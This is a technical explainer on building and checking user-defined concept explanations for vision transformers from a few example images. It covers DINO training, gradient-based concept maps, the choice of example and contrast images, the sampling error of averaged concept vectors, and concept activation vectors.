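# Explaining user-defined concepts in a vision transformer from a few example images

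## Vision transformers, their latent space and concepts given by example images

Concept-based explanation describes what a neural network computes in terms people already use, such as "stripes" or "hammer", rather than in pixels or single neurons. A few images that share a property can define a concept, even one that is not among the labels the network learned. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) defined concepts this way in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, using only about thirty pictures from a search engine for some of them.

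A vision transformer is an image model that cuts a picture into small squares and represents each square as a vector. These internal representations lie in a vector space called the model's latent space. The procedure turns the example images into one vector in that space, compares a new image with it, and traces the similarity back to regions of the image. It goes beyond older saliency maps, which are heat maps that show which regions mattered to an output but not what the network found in them. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, makes the same contrast and lists vision transformers among the architectures the field had neglected.

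### From pixels to a latent vector

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) built the vision transformer by changing as little as possible of an architecture from language processing. The model divides an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches with sides of P pixels. With P = 8, a colour photograph of a zebra measuring 224 × 224 pixels gives 784 patches, in a 28 × 28 grid. Each patch holds 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 numbers (three colour values per pixel), which a learned linear map converts into a vector of fixed length, called the patch token. In the small model ViT-S/8, that length is 384. The model also adds a learned vector for the patch's position, since it would otherwise have no record of where in the image each patch came from.

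One extra token joins the sequence, the [CLS] token (short for "class"). It belongs to no patch and starts out as the same learned vector for every image. All 785 tokens then go through a stack of identical-looking blocks, twelve in ViT-S/8, each with its own weights. A block has two steps. An attention step moves information between tokens, and a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then processes each token separately:

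z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

z stands for the tokens entering the block, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard mean and spread. The attention and MLP steps both add to a token instead of replacing it, so early information can remain in the last block. The MLP processes each token separately, so information about the image reaches [CLS] only through attention.

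Attention works with three learned matrices, which convert every token into a query, a key and a value. For the [CLS] token, the weight on patch i is

A_i = softmax(q_CLS · k_i / √d_k)

where q_CLS is the query of [CLS], k_i the key of patch i, and d_k the length of both. The dot product is large when query and key point the same way. Dividing by √d_k keeps it from growing merely because the vectors are long. The softmax exponentiates each result and divides by the total over all tokens, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. Suppose there were only three tokens, with d_k = 4 and dot products of 4, 2 and 0. Division by 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The attention step then adds up the tokens' values in these proportions and passes the sum, after one more linear map, to [CLS]. Queries and keys settle how much each patch contributes;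 values settle what it contributes.

ViT-S/8 does this in six parallel "heads" in every block, each with its own matrices. An attention map shows the weights A_i in the last layer. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Brocki, Binda and Chung, 2023) averages these weights over the heads. The resulting map is the same whether the user cares about the zebra's stripes or the grass behind it, so it cannot serve as a concept map without further work.

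The value of [CLS] after the last block is the image's latent vector l. In ViT-S/8, l has 384 unnamed coordinates. T_i denotes the token of patch i. Where the layer matters, it is the token entering the last attention layer.

Concepts are hard to locate in an image with a vision transformer because, by the last block, a patch token no longer describes only its own 8 by 8 pixels. Every earlier block has let it draw on the whole image. In the older convolutional networks, activations stay on a grid aligned with the image, and most concept methods rely on that alignment. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) shows the effect of losing it. Its method places named concepts on the right object parts in convolutional networks, but on a vision transformer its maps looked more like general saliency, and its score for the effect of deleting a concept was close to zero (0.02). A few concepts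 defined by colour or texture, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, did land in the right place, which is mildly encouraging for concepts like stripes but less so for object parts like beaks.

The other difficulty is that layers differ in what they encode. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons in all twelve blocks of four vision transformers, using an automatic method that matches the images that activate a neuron most strongly to common English words. Colours dominated the first block and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials also declined but did not disappear, while objects, animals and plants became dominant. A user may therefore have trouble finding "stripes" in the last layer, and more trouble finding "red". This evidence is only suggestive because it covers single neurons, and only the roughly 310 to 330 out of 768 per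 layer that passed a reliability threshold. A concept vector combines all the coordinates and may pick up what no single neuron encodes.

### Training without labels

A supervised classifier trains on labelled images and outputs one number per class, called a logit. Self-supervised training uses no labels. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced the DINO family of models, and Brocki and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model from this family.

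DINO trains two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher. From every training image it takes two large crops, which typically cover more than half the picture, and several small ones, and it distorts their colours and sharpness at random. The student processes all the crops and the teacher only the large ones. In each network a small additional module, the projection head, converts the final [CLS] vector into a probability distribution over a set of outputs that stand for nothing in particular. Training then reduces

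−Σ P_t log P_s

where P_t is the teacher's distribution for one crop and P_s the student's for a different crop of the same image. The sum is small when the student's distribution matches a confident one from the teacher. A scrap of striped flank and the whole zebra must therefore lead to similar outputs, although no label says "zebra".

Gradient descent updates only the student. The teacher's weights θ_t are a moving average of the student's weights θ_s, θ_t ← λθ_t + (1 − λ)θ_s, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1 during training. The two networks could match trivially by producing the same output for every image. Caron and colleagues prevent this with two operations on the teacher's output. Centring subtracts a running mean, which stops any one output dimension from dominating but on its own would push the output towards a uniform distribution. Sharpening, which uses a low softmax temperature,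 has the opposite effect. After training, the projection head is removed, leaving the vector l as the output.

The attention maps of these models follow the outlines of objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) cites a comparison in which masks made from the attention maps of a DINO model overlapped the true objects with a Jaccard score of 45.9, against 27.3 for a supervised vision transformer. The Jaccard score is the area two regions share, as a percentage of the area they cover together. This overlap is much of why DINO models are appealing for locating concepts.

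*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) kept the loss on [CLS] and added a patch loss, which trains the student to match the teacher's output for patches masked in the student's input. It used 142 million unlabeled images for training. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) increased the main part of the training data to 1,689 million images and the model to 6.7 billion parameters. DINOv3 is still the latest model in this line listed in the related work section of *PoseBench* (November 2026).

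A newer or longer-trained model with a better latent vector for the whole image does not automatically give better maps. During long DINOv3 training runs, classification from [CLS] kept improving, but segmentation from the patch tokens got worse after about 200,000 steps. Over the same period, the patch tokens grew more similar to [CLS] and so less specific to their own place in the image. Siméoni and colleagues countered this with "Gram anchoring", a loss that keeps the pairwise similarities among an image's patch tokens close to those from an earlier stage of training. DINOv3 also has four register tokens, extra tokens without a patch, which suppress certain artefacts in the patch tokens. At 224 pixels and a patch size of 16, it has 196 patch tokens, one [CLS] token and four register tokens, or 201 in total, and a map uses only the 196 patch tokens.

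A saliency map for "zebra" starts from the zebra logit and works backwards to the pixels that contributed to it. A DINO model is trained without labels, so it has no zebra logit, only l. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, had the same problem with models that generate images, and replaced the class score with the dot product between an image's latent vector and a concept vector. Here the similarity score g replaces the class score. The rest of the method needs only a single number that depends smoothly on the tokens, whether or not it comes from a class.

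### Gradients, and gradient times input

Working backwards from a number means taking its gradient, the rate at which the number changes with respect to each input. For example, if the score is s = 3a − 2b, raising a by 0.1 raises s by 0.3, and raising b by 0.1 lowers s by 0.2, so the gradient is (3, −2).

The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each input, not how much each input contributes to it. If a were 0, its gradient would still be 3, but a would add nothing to the score. Multiplying each gradient by the value of its input fixes this. At a = 2 and b = 1, a contributes 6 and b contributes −2, which sum to the whole score of 4.

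Each input's product with its gradient equals its contribution to s because s is linear. Suppose instead that s = a² + b, with a = 3 and b = 1, so s = 10. The gradient is (2a, 1) = (6, 1), and the products are 18 and 1. But a² contributes only 9, so the method gives a twice the credit it should. It still ranks the two inputs correctly here, but it may not for more complicated functions.

For an image the inputs are the coordinates of the tokens. The score of patch i is

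S_i = Σ_j T_ij · ∂g/∂T_ij

where T_ij is coordinate j of token T_i and the sum runs over all its coordinates. A positive S_i means that the patch, as it stands, pushes the similarity up, and a negative one that it pushes it down. The class-discriminative attention map (CDAM) of Brocki and colleagues applies this formula at the last attention layer. They call it a first-order estimate, exact only if the score depended linearly on the tokens, and softmax and layer normalisation are not linear.

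### Presence, location and dependence

A bright patch on a heat map is easy to overinterpret. An explanation of a concept such as stripes involves three separate questions: whether stripes are in the image (presence), where they are (location), and whether a classifier's decision depends on them (dependence). *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes a concept's vector, its location in an image and its contribution to a class.

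A heat map can highlight part of an image even when the concept is absent. Brocki and colleagues scale each heat map independently, so the brightest patch in an image without stripes may look as convincing as the brightest patch on a zebra. In one of their examples, a concept built from thirty zebra images highlighted part of an elephant's trunk, apparently because of the wrinkles. Before interpreting the map, one therefore has to determine whether the concept is present by comparing the image's similarity score g with the scores of other images.

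A classifier may not use all the information in the latent vector. The vector may contain a great deal about stripes, for example, while a classifier on top of it recognises zebras by body shape. For a self-supervised model, this issue arises only once somebody adds a classifier. Brocki and colleagues trained a linear one on ImageNet, a standard image collection with a thousand classes, and left the vision transformer unchanged; the classifier reached 77.0% accuracy. Whether its zebra logit relies on stripes depends on both the classifier and the latent space, so a map of g does not show it.

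### How the method came about

The idea of a concept as a direction in latent space predates vision transformers. In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) took a model that generates faces and subtracted the average latent vector of faces without eyeglasses from that of faces with them. Adding the difference, which they called a visual attribute vector, to the latent vector of a new face gave it eyeglasses. They warned that the method would have trouble with attributes that tend to occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. In 2018, Kim and colleagues brought user-chosen concepts to classifiers with the concept activation vector (CAV), which comes from a linear classifier that separates example images from contrast images. They used it to measure how much a "zebra" prediction depends on stripes. In 2019, Brocki and Chung's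 concept saliency maps traced similarity to a concept back to the pixels. Brocki and colleagues extended this to vision transformers with the concept-based version of CDAM in 2023, revised in 2024. Elisha and colleagues (2026) build concept vectors for vision transformers but restrict their location maps to convolutional networks, and they call localised concept explanation in transformers an open challenge. Lee and colleagues had already noted that an earlier attempt to combine whole-layer concept vectors with attribution to image regions met with "mediocre success".

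### The procedure, with stripes as the example

1. The user collects example images of stripes. Brocki and colleagues used ten, all from outside ImageNet and showing nothing but stripes. Some versions of the method also need contrast images, which have no stripes.
2. The vision transformer converts each example image into its latent vector l, and the user combines these into the concept vector l_c, in the simplest case by averaging them.
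3. A new image, say of a zebra, goes through the same model. Comparing its l with l_c gives the similarity score g, which bears on presence.
4. The user traces g back to the patch tokens and draws the scores S_i as a concept map, which bears on location. In the stripes example of Brocki and colleagues, the map marked the body of a zebra but not that of a cheetah. Another route compares the patch tokens with a concept vector directly.
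5. The user checks the map for faithfulness, for instance by blurring the patches with the highest scores and measuring whether g falls.
6. If there is a classifier on top of the model, the user tests for dependence by measuring whether a small step in the direction of the concept vector raises the "zebra" logit.

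## Choosing the example images and the contrast images

The user has a word in mind, such as "stripes", but the model processes only the pictures. Averaging their latent vectors keeps whatever the pictures have in common. Ten photographs of striped shirts on hangers share stripes, but also fabric, hangers, indoor light and a centered object. The concept vector mixes all of these, and the user cannot tell from its 384 unnamed coordinates how much each one contributes.

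Kim and colleagues showed this effect by making a CAV from ImageNet pictures of the concept "CEO" and ranking photographs of stripes by their cosine similarity to it. (The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) The top three photographs all showed pinstripes, presumably because pictures of CEOs tend to show suits and ties. When they ranked pictures of neckties against a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties. Three pictures per concept only illustrate the effect, but any user can run the same check. If a vector for "stripes" ranks plain shirts above a zebra, the example images have produced a vector for clothing instead.

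The variety within the set also determines how general the concept is. In *Show Me Examples*, Stracke, Bauer and colleagues (2026) trained a system that takes a few images, infers what they share, and generates pictures that match a new image in that respect. Given a new image of a tiger, the system generated tigers when the set consisted of felines, but more generic felines when the set consisted of assorted animals. By the same logic, thirty images of zebras define "zebra" much better than they define "stripes". A set for stripes should include awnings, fish, shirts and road markings, so that little except the stripes stays constant.

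### How many example images

Suppose the n example images are drawn independently from a large pool of pictures of the concept. The latent vectors of the pool have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the coordinates' variances, and it equals the average squared distance between an image's vector and μ. The spread is the square root of tr(Σ).

The concept vector l_c is the average of the n latent vectors. Squaring its distance from μ produces n² products, one for each ordered pair of images. A product of two different images averages to zero, because the images are independent. That leaves the n products of an image with itself, each worth tr(Σ) on average:

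E‖l_c − μ‖² = (1/n²) · n · tr(Σ) = tr(Σ)/n

With a spread of 1.0, the typical error for n images is therefore 1/√n, or 0.32 for 10 images, 0.18 for 30 and 0.10 for 100. Halving the error takes four times as many images.

This is the error relative to μ, the centre of the pool from which the user draws. If the pool contains only striped shirts, μ is the centre of striped shirts and not of stripes. Let t be the vector the user actually wants. Then

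E‖l_c − t‖² = tr(Σ)/n + ‖μ − t‖²

and n does not appear in the second term. A shared bias of length 0.5 soon dominates everything else:

| Example images | Typical error without shared bias | Typical error with a shared bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

In the biased case, adding seventy more shirts to the first thirty reduces the error by 0.02. Replacing some of the thirty shirts with other striped things could help far more. Near-duplicates cause a milder version of the same problem. Ten frames from one video, for example, are not independent, so they provide little more information than a single image.

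One example image can be enough for a usable heat map. In *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) made heat maps of an image's similarity to a set of example images, relative to a set of contrast images. They tried 1, 5, 20, 50, 100 and 200 example images, always with 1,500 contrast images. To score a map, they either added the pixels it ranked highest to a blurred copy of the image or blurred those pixels in the original, and measured how fast the similarity and a classifier's output changed. A single example image could perform well, and the results were similar for 20 or more.

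Geometry explains part of this. If the similarity score g is the dot product of l and l_c, an error in l_c changes g only through its component along l. An error of length 1.0 spread evenly over 384 dimensions has a component of only about 1.0/√384 ≈ 0.05 along any one direction. Real errors are less evenly spread, because images differ much more in some directions than in others, so 0.05 is optimistic.

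The test was also easy. The example images came from labelled classes, and for ImageNet Lin and colleagues used ten that are easy to classify, including golf balls, churches and parachutes. All the networks were convolutional. A map that highlighted the grass around a golf ball would have counted in the method's favour if the classifier relied on grass. The result is therefore evidence about sampling error, but much weaker evidence about whether one picture can convey what a user means. A user who supplies a single photograph of a striped shirt, for example, could mean the stripes or the shirt.

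The closest evidence for user-chosen concepts comes from Wenkmann and Garreau's *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). They drew example sets of different sizes for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", recomputed the CAV each time, and measured how much it varied between draws. Larger sets gave steadier vectors, both in a convolutional network and in the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They warn that a larger set can still represent the intended concept badly, which is another form of the bias term.

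It is better to drop a doubtful image than to keep it just to make the set larger. In tests by Stracke and colleagues, their system matched the new image in the right respect 54.6% of the time with two example images, 60.2% with four and 60.9% with seven. When they replaced one image in a set of five with a random one, accuracy fell from 60.2% to 51.7%, and with two replaced it fell to 39.8%. One wrong image in five thus reduced accuracy more than cutting the set from four images to two. Their system has a component trained to find what the images in a set share, so these figures do not apply directly to a plain average, but a stray image can also harm an average more than leaving it out would. A stray image at distance 2 from μ shifts an average of ten by about 0.2, while leaving it out raises the typical error only from 0.32 to 0.33.

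Twenty to thirty varied images are a reasonable default, and Kim and colleagues used thirty in some experiments. Ten can be enough for a simple texture, such as the stripes in Brocki and colleagues' example. Beyond thirty, making the set more varied usually helps more than making it larger.

### Whole photographs, crops and cut-outs

An example image can be a whole photograph, a crop around the concept, or a cut-out with the background removed. The arguments for each option rely more on how the transformer computes the latent vector than on experiments.

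Whole photographs resemble the model's training images. But l summarises the entire picture, so a striped tie that covers 3% of a portrait may contribute very little to it. In that case, the example set mostly defines "portrait". Whole photographs work best when the concept fills much of the frame or when the surroundings differ greatly between pictures.

Crops remove most of the surroundings and suit textures and object parts such as beaks. DINO models should cope well with them, since they are trained to match crops of the same image. The main risk is low resolution. A crop 40 pixels wide is blurry when enlarged to 224, and if every crop is blurry, blur becomes part of the concept. Enlarging a crop also enlarges its texture, so stripes in the example images may be much broader than those in the image the user wants to explain. Taking crops at several scales reduces this problem.

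Cutting out the objects removes their original backgrounds but can give the images other features in common. Thirty cut-out hammers on plain grey share the grey and a sharp outline as well as the hammer. To deal with the grey, the user can paste the objects onto varied backgrounds or give the contrast images the same grey background so that both sets share it.

Whichever format the user chooses, the concept's position in the images deserves attention. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which the CAV for a concept changed with the concept's position in the image. If the example images always show the hammer in the centre, they may define the concept "hammer in the centre" instead of just "hammer".

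### Where the images come from

Example images of the same concept from different sources can produce almost unrelated vectors. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed CAVs for 32 concepts twice, once from the ADE20k dataset and once from Pascal, using the same convolutional scene classifier. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine of 0.078 (0.087 in the paper's table). The cosine was 0.267 for "ceiling", 0.006 for "bag" and slightly negative for "rock". Two random directions in the 512-dimensional space of the network's last hidden layer typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative, so many of the pairs were hardly more alike than chance.

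Given one image with the concept and one without, the vectors from ADE20k still ranked the pair correctly about 92% of the time on average, and those from Pascal about 88%. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, many different directions can separate the same two groups of images, so high accuracy on held-out images from the same source is weak evidence that a vector represents the concept in general.

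Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' contents explain the gap. Pictures labelled "bedroom" in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while those in ADE20k show whole bedrooms. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. In another test, they explained the model's classes as weighted sums of concepts, and "dog" came out as important for recognising a corn field with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

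The comparison covered only the normals of trained classifiers. A classifier can use any coordinate that happens to separate the two groups in one dataset, so its normal may shift between datasets more than an average of latent vectors would. The cosine for averages could well be higher, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

They advise choosing images that resemble the model's training data. To test how well each dataset matched that data, they retrained the model's final layer on each dataset to reproduce the model's own predictions, which succeeded for 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. If the model was trained on a broad collection of images from the web, their advice is easy to follow for everyday objects but hard to follow for X-rays. It also makes sense to choose images that resemble the ones the user wants to explain. For example, a user with questions about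 wildlife photographs should take at least some of the images of stripes from outdoor scenes, even if fabric catalogues have cleaner ones.

### Random, matched and hard contrast images

The average of any set of photographs includes what all photographs have in common, and contrast images make it possible to remove this common part. In Lin and colleagues' tests, adding random contrast images improved the maps for all three of their models. With one of their methods, a classifier's probability for the correct class, averaged as pixels were restored, rose from 0.394 to 0.456 on ImageNet and from 0.701 to 0.840 on X-rays. Restoring pixels in random order gave 0.269 and 0.624.

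Random images from a large general collection are the usual choice because they cost nothing. Some of them will contain the concept, which does surprisingly little harm. Let the striped images have mean μ₁ and all others μ₀. If a fraction p of the contrast images has stripes, their mean is (1 − p)μ₀ + pμ₁, and subtracting this from μ₁ leaves

μ₁ − (1 − p)μ₀ − pμ₁ = (1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

If 5% of the contrast images are striped (p = 0.05), the vector becomes 5% shorter but keeps its direction, provided that those images resemble the examples. Cleaning the contrast set by hand is therefore rarely worth the effort. A contrast set drawn from a folder of safari photographs is more of a problem, because half the images might be striped (p = 0.5) and the rest also show animals.

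Using more contrast images makes the concept vector vary less, up to a point. When the vector is the difference between the two averages, Wenkmann and Garreau show that N random contrast images contribute a variance of tr(Σ₀)/N, where Σ₀ is the covariance of random images. Their experiments on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, are consistent with this result. For each N from 10 to 300, they computed 50 vectors with fresh contrast images. A curve fitted to the variances in one layer drops from about 0.73 at N = 10 to 0.03 at N = 300. They report comparable scaling for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. With one common type of linear classifier, however, the fitted curve for the same ResNet-50 layer levels off at about 0.49, so adding contrast images soon stops reducing the variance.

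They recommend as many contrast images as the user can afford. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, saw no apparent effect when they varied the number between 100 and 5,000. The two results are compatible, because Wenkmann and Garreau held the example images fixed, while a user's total error includes both sets:

tr(Σ)/n + tr(Σ₀)/N

With ten example images and a spread of 1.0 on both sides, the typical error is 0.45 for 10 contrast images, 0.33 for 100, and 0.32 for any larger number. About ten times as many contrast images as example images is enough, because almost all the remaining error then comes from the examples.

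Random contrast images don't correct a bias in the example images. If the examples are striped shirts and the contrast images are random, "shirt" separates the two sets as well as "stripes" does. Matched contrast images share the bias but lack the concept, such as plain shirts on the same hangers in the same light. If the latent space adds up the contributions of shirt and stripes, the shirt part appears in both averages and cancels. With the shared bias of 0.5 from the table above, ten striped shirts against an unlimited number of random images give a typical error of 0.59. Against only ten plain shirts, the bias disappears and the error falls to 0.45. The cancellation is never perfect in practice, but a few matched images can still reduce the error more than thousands of random ones.

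Hard contrast images show something close to the concept, such as dots or zigzags for stripes. Kim and colleagues used this design in many of their experiments, building a vector for stripes with images of dots and meshes as the contrast. The vector then measures whether an image is striped rather than dotted or meshed, not simply whether it is striped, so it leaves out whatever stripes share with dots, including being a regular pattern. Lin and colleagues showed the same effect on a vision transformer, using captions instead of images. In one photograph, contrasting "bee" with "flower" highlighted the bee, and reversing the contrast highlighted the flower.

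However, a vector for "stripes rather than dots" has no clear meaning for a picture of a plain wall, which may fall anywhere along it. Hard contrast images are therefore best for telling two candidates apart when the user already knows that one of them is present. For a general concept map, it is sensible to start with random images and add matched images once the user finds a particular bias.

### Checks before going on

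Every check below needs only the latent vectors, which the model has already computed, so each takes seconds.

Leaving out one example image at a time shows how much each affects the average latent vector. Removing image k from a set of n moves the average by exactly ‖l_k − l_c‖/(n − 1), where l_k is that image's latent vector and l_c is the average of all n. With ten images and a spread of 1.0, a typical shift is about 0.11. The user should inspect any image that causes twice that shift, but delete it only if it lacks the concept or shows it poorly. For example, a striped fish among nine striped shirts will stand out the most, but it also does the most to separate stripes from shirts. The user should also compute the similarity score of each left-out image against the vector from the others. If left-out images score no higher than contrast images, the set has no common feature that the model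 represents.

To estimate a concept vector's error, the user can split the images in half at random, compute a vector from each half and compare the two. For plain averages, the expected squared distance between the halves is 4·tr(Σ)/n, so half the distance between them estimates the typical error of the full average. With ten images and a spread of 1.0, the halves should lie about 0.63 apart, which gives an error of about 0.32. A single split gives a noisy estimate, so it is better to average over many. The check is most useful for CAVs from a trained classifier, because their error has no such simple formula.

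A random split cannot expose a shared bias because both halves contain it. Splitting by source can expose it, for example by comparing the vector from fabrics with the one from animals, or the vector from the user's own photographs with the one from search engine images. The comparison of ADE20k with Pascal was a large-scale split of this kind. If the vectors from two sources disagree much more than those from random halves, at least one of them includes something specific to its source.

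The concept's vector should be compared with vectors from random sets of images because, as Kim and colleagues point out, even a random collection produces a CAV. Obtaining a vector is therefore not evidence that the examples share a concept, and a high cosine between the vectors from two halves of the examples may be only weak evidence. Suppose the average vector of all photographs has length 1.0 and the concept adds a part of length 0.3 at right angles to it. The cosine between the concept's average and that of a large random set is then 1/√1.09, or about 0.96, even though the random set is unrelated to the concept. Subtracting the average of a large random collection from every vector before comparing them removes this effect.

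The user can then draw, for example, 99 random sets of the same size as the example set and measure how far each set's average lies from the average of the whole collection. If the example images had nothing in common, their average would lie farther out than all 99 only about once in a hundred tries. Passing this test shows that the images have something in common, but not that it is the intended concept, since ten beach photographs would pass as easily as ten pictures of stripes. A better check is to compare the example set with a decoy set that is similar but lacks the concept, such as plain shirts if the examples are striped shirts. If the two sets' vectors are nearly the same after the subtraction, the example vector represents shirts rather than stripes.

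If a set of example images fails the comparison with random sets, it may be too small or too mixed. If it still fails after the user has added clear examples, the model may not represent the concept at that layer. Lin and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of their method, which cannot explain similarity to a set of images the model has learned nothing about.

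## Turning the images into a concept vector and a similarity score

A set of example images that passes these checks still consists of n separate latent vectors l₁, …, l_n. To compare a new image with the concept, the user has to combine them into one concept vector l_c and choose a similarity score g. For CDAM, Brocki and colleagues make the simplest choice on both counts. They average the latent vectors,

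l_c = m₁ = (1/n) Σ_k l_k

and use the dot product, g = l · l_c. They name cosine and L2 distance (ordinary straight-line distance) as other options. A dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products, so g is the new image's mean similarity to the examples.

The plain average needs no contrast images or training, and with few images its sampling error is as small as any method can achieve. But m₁ contains everything the example images share, including what they share with all other photographs.

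### When all images share a large component

Suppose a latent space has three coordinates. The first is large for any photograph, the second measures stripes, and the third measures foliage, which is unrelated to stripes. The striped example images average (10, 2, 0), and other images average (10, 0, 0). Image A, at (12, 0, 1), has no stripes. Image B, at (9, 2, 0), and Image C, at (10, 2, 4), both have as many stripes as the average example, but Image C also has a lot of foliage.

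| Image | Dot product with the average | Cosine with the average | L2 distance to the average | Dot product with the difference (0, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average other image | 100 | 0.981 | 2 | 0 |
| A (no stripes) | 120 | 0.977 | 3 | 0 |
| B (stripes) | 94 | 1.000 | 1 | 4 |
| C (stripes and foliage) | 104 | 0.931 | 4 | 4 |

The dot product with the plain average ranks B last, behind even the average image without stripes. B gains 2 × 2 = 4 points for its stripes but loses 10 because its first coordinate is 9 instead of 10. Cosine correctly ranks B first but wrongly ranks C below A, because the foliage turns C's vector away from the average. L2 distance also ranks C below A. The last column uses the examples' average minus the other images' average, which gives both striped images 4 and the other two 0.

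More generally, let m₀ be the average of the other images and d = m₁ − m₀ what the concept adds. Then

l · m₁ = l · m₀ + l · d

and the first term has nothing to do with the concept. If it were the same for every image, it would raise all scores equally and do no harm. The trouble is that it varies between images, and a long m₀ magnifies this variation. In the example, one unit of the first coordinate counts for as much as five units of stripes.

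The concept map has the same problem. With a dot product, the score of each patch is linear in the concept vector, so it splits in the same way:

S_i(m₁) = S_i(m₀) + S_i(d)

The part S_i(m₀) is the same for every concept, so where it dominates, the maps for "stripes" and "hammer" look alike. In the examples that Brocki and colleagues show, the maps for "zebra" and "african elephant" on the same picture differ clearly, so the common part did not dominate there. There are too few examples to tell whether that holds in general.

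### How large the shared component is in practice

The average cosine between random pairs of images measures the size of their common component. For vectors of length 1, this average equals the squared length of their mean (ignoring pairs of an image with itself, which hardly matter in a large collection).

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the average cosine similarity between image embeddings from CLIP's vision transformer and got 0.47 for 5,000 everyday photographs. The mean of the normalized embeddings therefore has a length of √0.47 ≈ 0.69. Even the least similar pair had a cosine of 0.05. In an untrained convolutional network with random weights, the average was 0.99, which suggests that much of the common component comes from the architecture rather than from what photographs have in common.

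For DINOv2, *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.298 between cluster centres, equivalent to a mean of length 0.55. The cosine between single images is probably lower, because averaging images into a centre removes their individual differences. Subtracting the overall mean reduced the average cosine between centres to −0.001, but the arithmetic more or less guarantees a value near zero.

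Other models have much less anisotropy. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, sampled hidden vectors from every layer of four transformer image models. BEiT and DeiT had clearly positive average cosine similarities in at least some layers, the original ViT had low values throughout, and MiT had almost no anisotropy. Medical images may be a harder case. Restrepo et al. (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings*, argue that these images vary less than everyday photographs and should therefore lie closer together in latent space.

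Because the models differ so much, the common component is worth measuring in the model being used, and a few hundred random photographs are enough to do so. If their average cosine similarity is close to zero, m₁ and m₁ − m₀ are nearly the same vector, and the choice between them hardly matters.

### Subtracting the average of the contrast images

If the common component is not negligible, the user can remove it by using the difference of the two averages as the concept vector:

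l_c = m₁ − m₀ = (1/n) Σ_k l_k − (1/N) Σ_j l′_j

Here l′_j are the latent vectors of the N contrast images. This has the same form as the eyeglasses vector of Larsen and colleagues. With about ten times as many contrast images as example images, the subtraction adds little sampling error.

Brocki and Chung built their concept saliency maps on this vector. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short latent vector and reconstructs the image from it. They trained it on a collection of 202,593 photographs of faces with labels for 40 attributes, and its latent vectors had 400 coordinates. The method then has three steps:

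1. Average the latent vectors of faces with an attribute, such as smiling, and subtract the average for faces without it. Brocki and Chung used 2,000 images per attribute.
2. Take the dot product of this vector with the latent vector of a new face.
3. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every pixel and draw it as a map.

The maps for eyebrows and hats marked the expected regions. For smiles, one way of computing the gradient marked the mouth and chin, while another marked the teeth and cheeks.

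Brocki and Chung also inserted artificial squares into some of the faces, blue in one run and black in another. In both runs, the score cleanly separated faces with a square from faces without one. The map highlighted the blue square but missed the black one, and they attribute the miss to the gradient calculation. A poor map is therefore not enough reason to discard a concept vector, and it is better to check first how well the scores separate images with and without the concept.

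### The normal of a linear classifier

A concept activation vector (CAV) comes from a classifier instead. The user labels the example images t = 1 and the contrast images t = 0, then fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that w · l + b predicts the label. The CAV is w, which is at right angles to the boundary between the two sets. There are several ways to fit w. Logistic regression sets the probability of the concept to 1/(1 + e^−(w·l + b)) and makes the given labels as probable as possible. A support vector machine looks for the widest gap between the sets. Ridge regression minimises

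Σ_k (t_k − w · l_k − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over both sets and a larger λ keeps w shorter. Ridge regression has an explicit solution, which shows how a CAV relates to the difference of averages:

w ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀)

S is the scatter matrix, which measures how much the latent vectors vary around their own set's average, and I is the identity matrix. The classifier starts from the difference vector and shrinks its components along directions in which images of the same set vary a lot. When λ is very large, this adjustment disappears and w points along m₁ − m₀.

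With few images, the adjustment is mostly guesswork, because S has 73,920 distinct entries in 384 dimensions, and 30 example images plus 300 contrast images can't determine them. A flat boundary can also almost always separate 385 or fewer points in 384 dimensions, even if their labels are random. The classifier will therefore reach 100% accuracy on its training images whether or not they share a concept, and the direction of w will depend largely on λ. This may partly explain why Wenkmann and Garreau found that one common type of CAV kept varying between draws however many contrast images they added.

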